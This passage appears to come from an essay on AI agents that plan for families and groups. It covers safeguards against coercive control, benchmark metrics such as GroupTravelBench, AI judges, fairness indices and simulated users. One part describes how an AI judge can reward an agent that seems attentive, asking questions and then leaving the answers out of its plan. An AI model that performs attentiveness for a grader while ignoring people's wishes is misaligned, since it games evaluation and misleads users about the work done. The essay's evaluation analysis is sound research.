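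Victims had trouble proving the abuse because the devices rarely showed any sign of it. Those who still lived with the abuser could do almost nothing to stop it. The paper also cites earlier research showing that whoever installs a home device has the most control over it and may deliberately limit what others can do. An agent that Ben set up for the family would start with the same imbalance.

These interviews can't show how common such abuse is, because the researchers looked for people who had seen it. eSafety's *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* cites a representative survey of more than 4,500 Australian adults, in which 51% had experienced some form of abuse through technology. Of those, 37% (about 19% of all the adults surveyed) said it had happened in a relationship with a current or former partner. These figures cover all technology, including phones and social media.

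Brodie reports in *Lessons from the Frontline* that referrals to the British charity Refuge's specialist team for technology-facilitated and economic abuse rose by 78% between the financial years 2024/25 and 2025/26. Greater awareness could explain part of that rise. Brodie also reports that abusers use smart assistants covertly.

An AI agent could make such control easier. An abuser with a camera, a shared calendar and access to his partner's email has to piece the information together himself. If an agent read all three, he could ask it where his partner was on Tuesday afternoon. Brown, Harkin and Tanczer (2025), in *Safeguarding the “Internet of Things” for Victim-Survivors of Domestic and Family Violence*, argue that developers should anticipate such misuse and design for safety from the start.

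### Five safeguards

The following safeguards are deductions from this evidence, not tested designs.

A plan should leave no member worse off than their outside option, which is what they would get without the plan. Suppose Ben wants Chloe to spend Saturday clearing out the garage. That is worth 2 points to her, and her usual Saturday is worth 5, so the plan must also offer her something worth at least 3. But if Ben threatens to ground her, and a Saturday in her room is worth only 1, the original plan would pass if the agent treated being grounded as her outside option. The agent should therefore base the outside option on what she would ordinarily have, not on what someone threatens.

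The same problem arises between adults. Pollak describes a model in which spouses who can't agree stay in an uncooperative marriage rather than divorce. The economist Theodore Bergstrom summed up this alternative as "harsh words and burnt toast". A partner who can make life at home unpleasant can therefore worsen the other's outside option. The rule also isn't enough by itself, since Becker's altruist obeys it and still gets his way in everything else.

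Each member also needs a channel to the agent that nobody else can read, including whoever set up the agent. Suppose Ana asks how to stop Ben from seeing her location. If her question appears in a shared activity log, or the confirmation goes to Ben's email address, the channel has put her at risk. An agent that can't keep messages from the account's owner should warn her before she writes anything. The agent also can't be sure who is holding her phone, so it shouldn't bring the subject up again unless asked.

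Members should be able to opt out without losing unrelated help. Suppose Ana's mother doesn't want her hospital appointments in the family calendar. The agent should remove them and keep arranging her lifts to dinner. If it arranged lifts only for people who shared their whole calendar, she might feel forced to share the appointments. Bystanders can opt out only if they know about the agent, so when it writes to the neighbors about the laundry room, it should explain who it works for and how they can object.

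No majority should be able to decide certain matters for someone else. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe would each gain 4 points if Ana's mother gave up her flat and moved in with them. Ana, who thinks her mother is lonely, enters a gain of 1 point for her. The plan wins a vote by three to one, has a high total score and, by these scores, leaves nobody below their outside option. But Ana's guess may be wrong, and the flat is her mother's home, so only her mother's own agreement should count. The same rule should apply to medical care, private messages, friendships and the decision to leave the group.

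An agent should limit how much it monitors one member for another. If Ben asks for a message when Chloe arrives at an away match, the agent can send it, provided Chloe knows about it and the tracking ends when she arrives. If he asks for a list of everywhere Ana went last month, the agent should refuse, because no joint plan needs it. At work, an agent may know which junior employees answer messages late at night. It can use this to avoid scheduling early meetings for them, but it shouldn't rank them for their manager.

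### Where the safeguards conflict

Chloe's parents have a rule that they can see her location after 10 p.m., and she opts out. Her right to opt out and the limit on monitoring support her choice, but she is 15 and her parents are responsible for her safety. The agent can start by separating the rule's purpose from its method. Chloe could send a message when she sets off for home, and the agent would share her location only if she was half an hour late and didn't answer.

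If she refuses every method, her parents should decide, and the agent should tell her exactly what they can see. It shouldn't let her believe she has opted out while it is still tracking her. But if Ana's mother understands the risk and refuses a sensor that would detect a fall, her refusal should stand, however much Ana worries.

The private channel can also conflict with safety. Suppose Chloe tells the agent in confidence that she is about to get into a car with a driver who has been drinking. The agent should urge her not to go and offer to find another way home. If she goes anyway, it should alert a parent, and it should have told her from the start that it would break confidence in cases of serious danger. But if Chloe had written that a parent was hurting her, alerting a parent could put her in more danger, so the agent should direct her to someone outside the home, such as a child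 protection service.

One member's veto can also make others worse off. If Ana's mother refuses to move out of her flat, Ana may have to keep driving across town every day, which could leave her below her outside option. Limiting each member's veto to their own life helps. Ana's mother can refuse to move, but she can't require Ana to make the trip, so the family still has to discuss paid help or fewer visits.

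Suppose the agent notifies everyone whenever somebody changes who can see what. This protects Ana if Ben tries to give himself access to her messages, but it also alerts Ben when she removes his access to her location. The agent should therefore always notify people when someone gains access to their information, but let them withdraw access to their own information without notifying anyone.

Even then, Ben may notice that Ana's location has disappeared. If she is afraid of him, the agent shouldn't change the setting automatically for her protection. It should explain that he may notice, offer her the number of a domestic abuse service, and let her decide when to change it.

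## Measuring how well an agent helps a group

An agent can respect every safeguard and still plan a group's Saturday badly. A developer who judges its plans by asking users to rate the answers they received can miss the coordination loss completely.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe had rated the assistant on that first Thursday evening. All three might have given it 5 out of 5, although their answers needed the car in three places at once. The average rating is

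*(r₁(a₁) + r₂(a₂) + … + rₙ(aₙ)) / n*

where *aᵢ* is the answer to member *i* and *rᵢ* is that member's rating of it. Each rating depends on only one answer, so a clash between two answers can't lower the average.

Waiting until Sunday to ask would help, because Chloe would know by then that she had missed her match. But people can't compare a plan with one they never saw. In the example with one car and two slots, an agent that serves Ana first gives her the morning and Chloe the afternoon. Both are pleased, and Ben may think there was no room for him. None of their ratings would show that another plan was worth seven more points.

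People may also like an agent that doesn't improve the result. In *GroupGPT*, Shen and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who had used an assistant in real group chats. Some 64% felt it joined in at the right moments, and 61% would recommend it. These answers are useful to a developer, but they don't show whether the groups made better decisions. In the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues, people reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which AI facilitators shifted where the money went. The researchers recommend measuring outcomes, process and people's impressions separately.

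A measure for groups needs four things that individual ratings leave out:

- **The joint outcome:** what the members' actions are worth together.
- **Its spread:** how much each member gets, and who gets least.
- **Feasibility:** whether people can carry out the plan as written.
- **The process:** whether the agent asked everyone, kept confidences and took up a reasonable amount of people's time.

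Measuring how a group discusses a decision can reveal differences between agent designs that produce the same outcome. In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, groups chose the right candidate equally often whether they had one shared facilitator or a private one for each member. But groups with the shared facilitator brought up an average of 2.3 facts about that candidate that only one member knew, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator. Groups with private facilitators repeated commonly known facts about half as often as groups without a facilitator, after adjusting for the length and content of the discussion. So the two designs may help in different ways.

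Members can also judge the process themselves. For *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), 89 people chatted in groups of two to four and then wrote messages that could have helped their group. Each member separately marked the best moment for each message or said it shouldn't appear. Of the 1,091 judgments, 707 came from people other than the message's author. A similar exercise could show whether an interruption that helps Ana annoys Chloe.

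### What GroupTravelBench measures

GroupTravelBench, the simulated group chat for planning trips, covers all four parts to some extent. Cheng and colleagues built its 650 tasks using real user profiles, places and ticket prices. Each task involves planning a trip of two to seven days to one or more Chinese cities. The groups range from couples to three-generation families, and 77% of the tasks contain at least one conflict between travelers.

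Each simulated traveler has a hidden table of about 23 preferences. The traveler mentions one to three of them at the start and reveals others only when the agent asks or when something threatens a strong preference. The agent can look up flights, trains, hotels and opening hours, and it gets one chance to submit a plan.

Each preference has one of four strengths, which determine the traveler's score *u*:

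| Strength | If the plan includes it | If the plan leaves it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Must | +2 | 0 |
| Prefer | +1 | 0 |
| Avoid | −1 | 0 |
| Reject | −2 | 0 |

Going over a traveler's budget or daily activity limit also costs 2 points. If a traveler has agreed to a compromise, the score uses the revised preferences. Four measures then follow:

- *Completeness = 100 × preferences the agent recorded correctly / preferences it could have recorded*
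- *Group utility = (u₁ + … + uₙ − split penalty) / n*
- *Fairness = 100 × lowest u / highest u*
- *Validity = 100 × plans that pass all nine checks / all plans*

The split penalty is *K* − 1 points each time the group divides into *K* smaller groups. If three travelers score 9, 6 and 3 and the group splits once into two, group utility is (18 − 1) / 3 ≈ 5.7 and fairness is 33%. The validity checks include a hotel for every night, opening hours, overlapping activities and transport between places.

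An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, also rates the process. The table shows the five models with the highest group utility out of the nine in the main test:

| Model | Group utility | Completeness | Fairness | Valid plans | AI judge, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10.47 | 64% | 54.2% | 8% | 92.3 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 9.66 | 31% | 52.1% | 7% | 57.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 8.63 | 30% | 44.9% | 12% | 62.2 |
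| Qwen3-235B | 7.35 | 26% | 49.0% | 3% | 45.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.21 | 31% | 48.1% | 1% | 85.2 |

No model scored above 54.2% on fairness or 12% on validity. Many of the models barely negotiated, and across four of them, about two-thirds of tasks ended without an accepted compromise. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the missing preferences are part of the problem, because an agent can't notice a conflict over a preference it never discovered.

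The validity figures may make the plans look worse than they are in practice. By far the most common error was a missing entry for local transport between two activities, and a single such gap makes the whole plan invalid. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made this error about 42,000 times in 1,950 runs, or more than 20 times per run. Some of these gaps may hide an impossible journey, while others may be a short walk the agent didn't write down. Still, 92% of the plans behind the best utility score failed at least one check, so that score mostly describes plans that weren't ready to use.

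The fairness figures also need careful reading because the agents were told to maximize the total score across all travelers, with no instruction to make the result even. In Du's experiment with two people's ratings, models applied a stated rule reliably, so agents told to aim for an even result might have been fairer. Travelers with more wishes can also earn more points, so even a plan that grants every wish could score below 100% on fairness.

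Fairness fell from about 75% in groups of two to about 35% in groups of six. Cheng and colleagues conclude that coordination becomes much harder as groups grow, but part of the drop occurs because larger groups tend to have a wider gap between their lowest and highest scores, even when the agent treats everyone the same. Suppose each traveler's score is a random number between 5 and 15. In a group of two, the lowest score averages 8.3 and the highest 11.7, for a ratio of 71%. In a group of six, the averages are 6.4 and 13.6, for a ratio of 47%.

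The results probably understate what current agents can do. The nine models include none from Anthropic or Google and none of OpenAI's newer models, such as GPT-5.6-sol. GPT-5.1 also ran without extended reasoning, unlike nearly all the others.

### What the AI judge rewards

GPT-5.1 came second with the AI judge but fifth on group utility, and only 1% of its plans were valid. These results are compatible because the judge and the formulas look at different things. The judge rates five aspects of the process from 1 to 5:

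- whether the agent invented facts
- whether it used its tools sensibly
- how well it asked questions
- how it handled conflicts
- whether the plan suits people's needs, with time for meals and rest

Its instructions tell it not to rate formatting, the consistency of times or exact matches with preferences, because the formulas cover these.

The judge therefore rewards an agent that seems attentive. GPT-5.1 nearly matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro on asking questions and handling conflicts, and it used more rounds of conversation than any other model, but it recorded only 31% of the preferences. At home, an agent could ask Chloe a thoughtful question about the holiday, thank her and then leave her answer out of the plan, and a judge that looked mainly at the conversation might still rate it highly.

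Cheng and colleagues checked the judge against people. Three people rated 100 of the conversations, and the judge's ratings differed from theirs by 0.77 points on average. The median of the three human ratings differed from them by 0.62 points, the smallest difference any single rating could have achieved, so the judge matched these raters almost as closely as possible. But the raters were assessing other people's trips, so their agreement with the judge doesn't show that a traveler would have been happy with the plan.

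### Measuring how evenly a plan treats people

The family's three holidays show how measures of evenness behave. Jain's index, which Paliskara and Namchittai used for their teams of agents, comes from Jain, Chiu and Hawe (1984), in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation*. For scores *x₁* to *xₙ*, it is

*(x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (n × (x₁² + … + xₙ²))*

For holiday P, this gives 19² / (3 × 165) ≈ 0.73. If some members get equal amounts and the rest get nothing, the index equals the fraction of members who get something, so it would be 0.33 if only one person in a family of three got anything.

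| Measure | P | Q | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores of Ana, Ben and Chloe | 10, 8, 1 | 7, 7, 4 | 5, 5, 5 |
| Total | 19 | 18 | 15 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Lowest divided by highest | 10% | 57% | 100% |
| Jain's index | 0.73 | 0.95 | 1 |

GroupTravelBench uses the ratio of the lowest score to the highest, which depends on only two people's scores. If Ben's score for P fell from 8 to 2, the ratio would stay at 10%, while Jain's index would fall to 0.54. Jain and colleagues raised this objection to the ratio when they proposed their index.

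Both measures give a perfect result when everyone is equally unhappy. A holiday that all three members scored 1 would get 100% and an index of 1, the same as R. If they all scored it 0, both formulas would divide zero by zero. Paliskara and Namchittai left such runs out when they calculated Jain's index, so runs in which a team failed all its users counted as neither fair nor unfair.

Negative scores cause stranger results, and GroupTravelBench allows them because it subtracts points for unwanted items. If one traveler scores −2 and another −4, the formula, taken literally, gives −4 / −2, or a fairness of 200%. With scores of 8 and −2, it gives −25%. Jain and colleagues restricted their index to scores of zero or more.

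The index also depends on where the scale starts. Jain and colleagues proved that adding the same positive amount to everyone's score raises the index unless the scores are already equal. If the family added 10 points to every score for P, the index would rise from 0.73 to 0.95, and P would look as even as Q, although the holiday itself would be no different.

Each member's score should be measured from their outside option, as with coordination loss. If a plan leaves someone below that level, an evaluator should report it directly instead of putting a negative number into an index. A family will probably learn more from the total and the lowest score than from any single measure of fairness. For example, R has a perfect fairness index, but its total is four points lower than P's.

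### Choosing something to compare with

A score means little without a comparison, and the choice of comparison can turn a failure into a success. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each have a personal agent, and the three agents exchange messages about the car. Over many Saturdays like the one with two slots, their plans average 16 points. The figures for the shared agent and for the family without AI are also invented, while the other two come from the original example:

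| Baseline | Average points | What it reveals about the personal agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact optimum | 20 | They lose 4 points, or 20% of what was possible |
| One shared agent | 18 | Half of that loss disappears when one agent plans for everyone |
| Per-request service | 13.7 | Coordinating through messages gains the family 2.3 points |
| The family without AI | 17 | The family would do better by planning for itself |

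A company that compared the agents only with its older assistant, which handled each request separately, would correctly report an improvement. The comparison would not show that the family would do better by talking over breakfast than by using the agents.

Measuring the full coordination loss requires a comparison with the exact optimum, which is often unavailable. Paliskara and Namchittai could calculate it for the shared computing budget because every job had a fixed value. GroupTravelBench allows too many possible trips to find the best one, so nobody knows how close a utility of 10.47 is to the optimum. For a real family, the optimum also depends on how honestly and carefully people scored their wishes.

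Both benchmarks can rank agents and arrangements, but they can't show that any of them helps a group, because neither included a group of people planning without AI for comparison.

Evaluators should also compare the agent with a simple reminder. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues compared their AI facilitator with a human facilitator, no facilitator, and a single message encouraging members to share information. A family could test a note on the fridge that says, "Before you book anything, tell the others when you need the car." If the note works as well as an agent, family members don't need to give a company access to their calendars.

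### Simulated people

Most tests of group agents use language models in place of the group's members because real families are expensive to recruit and can't repeat the same day 20 times. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this substitution matters. In the study, 451 people played customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks, and 31 simulated customers then did the same tasks with the same customer service agent.

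The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable. The simulated customers tended to stay polite, complain less when things went wrong and give more information at once. For example, 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. In a small trial, instructions based on these findings made some features more lifelike but lowered the overall realism score.

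*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. Simulated customers overstated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. They were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

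These two studies involved one customer at a time. Groups also involve relationships between members, which are harder to simulate. According to *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025), coordination and emerging leadership were noticeably weaker in simulated teams than in human ones, and the agents had no shared past. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) warns that simulated people can reproduce a group's overall level of cooperation without behaving like the individuals in it. That would be a serious flaw in a test of fairness, because fairness depends on who gives way to whom.

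The problem predates language models. *Evaluating Music Recommender Systems for Groups* (2017) reports that nearly all such systems were tested on artificial groups of people who had never interacted.

It is hard to say whether using simulated travelers makes GroupTravelBench's results too high or too low. The travelers may not volunteer preferences, which makes the agent's job harder than it would be with a talkative family. But they also make it easier by stating each wish as strongly as they feel it, whereas Chloe might say "fine with me" about a plan she hates. The travelers can't address one another, so nobody forms an alliance, brings up last year's holiday or persuades a partner.

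Automatic scores can also differ from people's judgments. In the customer service tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that an AI judge, GPT-5.1, rated the agent higher than the customers did on human-likeness and willingness to use it again, but was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete. The fixed rule was no more reliable. Of the conversations it marked as failures, people considered 70.6% to be successes, and of those it passed, they considered 33% to be failures or only partial successes. A group benchmark can go wrong in the same ways when it scores a plan for people who never took part.

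Zhou and colleagues still consider simulators useful for quick, broad comparisons. They recommend repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people and checking whether the ranking of agents stays the same.

### What field studies have found

Few researchers have watched agents help real families plan. *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* (2026) reviewed 53 studies of language models in family learning. Most concerned a child and a parent, with less evidence on other family relationships and lasting routines.

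Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested joint plans at home in a small trial, reported in *ParPal*. They gave 11 families in China a system, built on GPT-4o, that divided a child's weekly learning into small tasks and assigned them to parents or grandparents. Each family tried it for a week, and six continued for a second.

In interviews, caregivers said that responsibilities were clearer and that previously unnoticed work got more recognition. But usage records showed that over half the families stopped carrying out the tasks the system assigned, even as they kept using its individual help, such as checking homework answers. A satisfaction survey alone could have missed this change.

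Experts who rated sample plans before the trial had seen a similar weakness. On a three-point scale, GPT-4o's plans averaged 2.96 for covering the necessary work but only 2.43 for being practical. One plan had a grandfather teach English vocabulary, though nothing indicated that he spoke English. Others scheduled tasks when nobody was free, or assigned two parents to something one could easily do alone. Chen, Xie and colleagues argue that planners should weigh the effort of arranging joint activities against their benefits.

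Counting completed tasks also gave an inaccurate picture of who had contributed. Some mothers handed work to grandparents in person, and the system didn't record the handover. Some caregivers saw the totals as a competition. If Ana spends an hour rearranging Saturday so that Ben can drive, a count of finished tasks includes Ben's drive but not Ana's work.

The trial had no comparison group, and the researchers recruited families partly through people they knew. The 23 participants were all parents or grandparents, so the children whose weeks the system had planned gave no ratings.

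The evidence from workplaces covers a longer period. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) describes a shared agent that joined more than 20 teams at a large technology company for five months. It worked in group chats, documents and meetings, and it couldn't use private conversations in the group. People and the agent exchanged over 41,000 turns, which shows sustained use in real work but not whether the teams made better plans. A team might write to an agent often because the agent is useful or because it keeps making mistakes.

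### A test with real groups

A convincing test would combine the realism of these field studies with the comparisons that simulations allow. For families who share a car, it could work like this:

1. Before any planning, each member privately lists what they want from the coming fortnight, how much each wish matters and what they would do without a joint plan. The agent doesn't see these answers.
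2. A random draw decides whether the family plans without AI, with a simple reminder, with an assistant that handles each request separately, or with a shared agent.
3. Raters who don't know which arrangement the family used score the plan against the private answers and check that people could carry it out.
4. Each member privately says how the result compares with their outside option, whether the plan was fair and whether they felt able to object.
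5. Two weeks later, the researchers find out which steps happened, who did them and how much time everyone spent on planning.

The private list has to come first. If the researchers scored a plan only against the wishes the agent had collected, an agent that never asked Chloe anything would lose no points for ignoring her wishes. People also change their minds during a discussion, so Parisi and colleagues had participants divide the money privately before and after each conversation to measure the change.

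The researchers should also hear from bystanders, such as Ana's mother, who may have had to wait an hour for dinner.

Checking whether families follow through on the plans can reverse the result. Suppose a shared agent's plans are worth 18 points each but families carry out only 60% of them, while they carry out 90% of simpler plans worth 16 points each. If an abandoned plan is worth nothing, the agent's plans average 10.8 points and the simpler ones average 14.4.

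Families could try several arrangements in random order, so that each family serves as its own comparison. But habits can carry over. A family that learns to check everyone's plans during its fortnight with the shared agent may keep doing so afterward, making the next arrangement look better than it is. Assigning each family to only one arrangement avoids this but requires more families.

The number of people in such a study can be misleading, because members of one group tend to give similar answers. If dinner goes badly, it goes badly for everyone. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

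*1 + (m − 1) × ICC*

Here *m* is the size of each group and *ICC* is the within-group correlation, which is 0 if members are no more alike than strangers and 1 if all members of a group give the same answer. With 100 groups of four and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. The 400 participants therefore provide about as much information as 400 / 2.5 = 160 independent people. For a result near 50%, the margin of error grows from about 5 percentage points to almost 8.

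With a correlation of 1, the 400 people would count as only 100. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* notes that there is then no advantage in asking more than one person per group. A study of agents would still need to ask everyone, to find out whether one member is unhappy. But recruiting more groups adds more information than recruiting larger ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 400 people recruited as 200 pairs would count as about 267 independent people.

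The correction applies to members' individual answers. A plan's total value, its lowest score and whether the family carried it out are facts about the whole group, so 100 groups provide only 100 observations of each. Parisi and colleagues likewise treated the group as the unit when they planned the size of their study. If every family tries two arrangements, their formula with the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference) comes to roughly

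*number of groups = 7.85 / d²*

where *d* is the average difference between the arrangements divided by the standard deviation of that difference across families. A moderate difference of 0.35 requires 65 families, and a small one of 0.2 requires 197. With 11 families, as in the ParPal trial, a study could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.84, which is very large.
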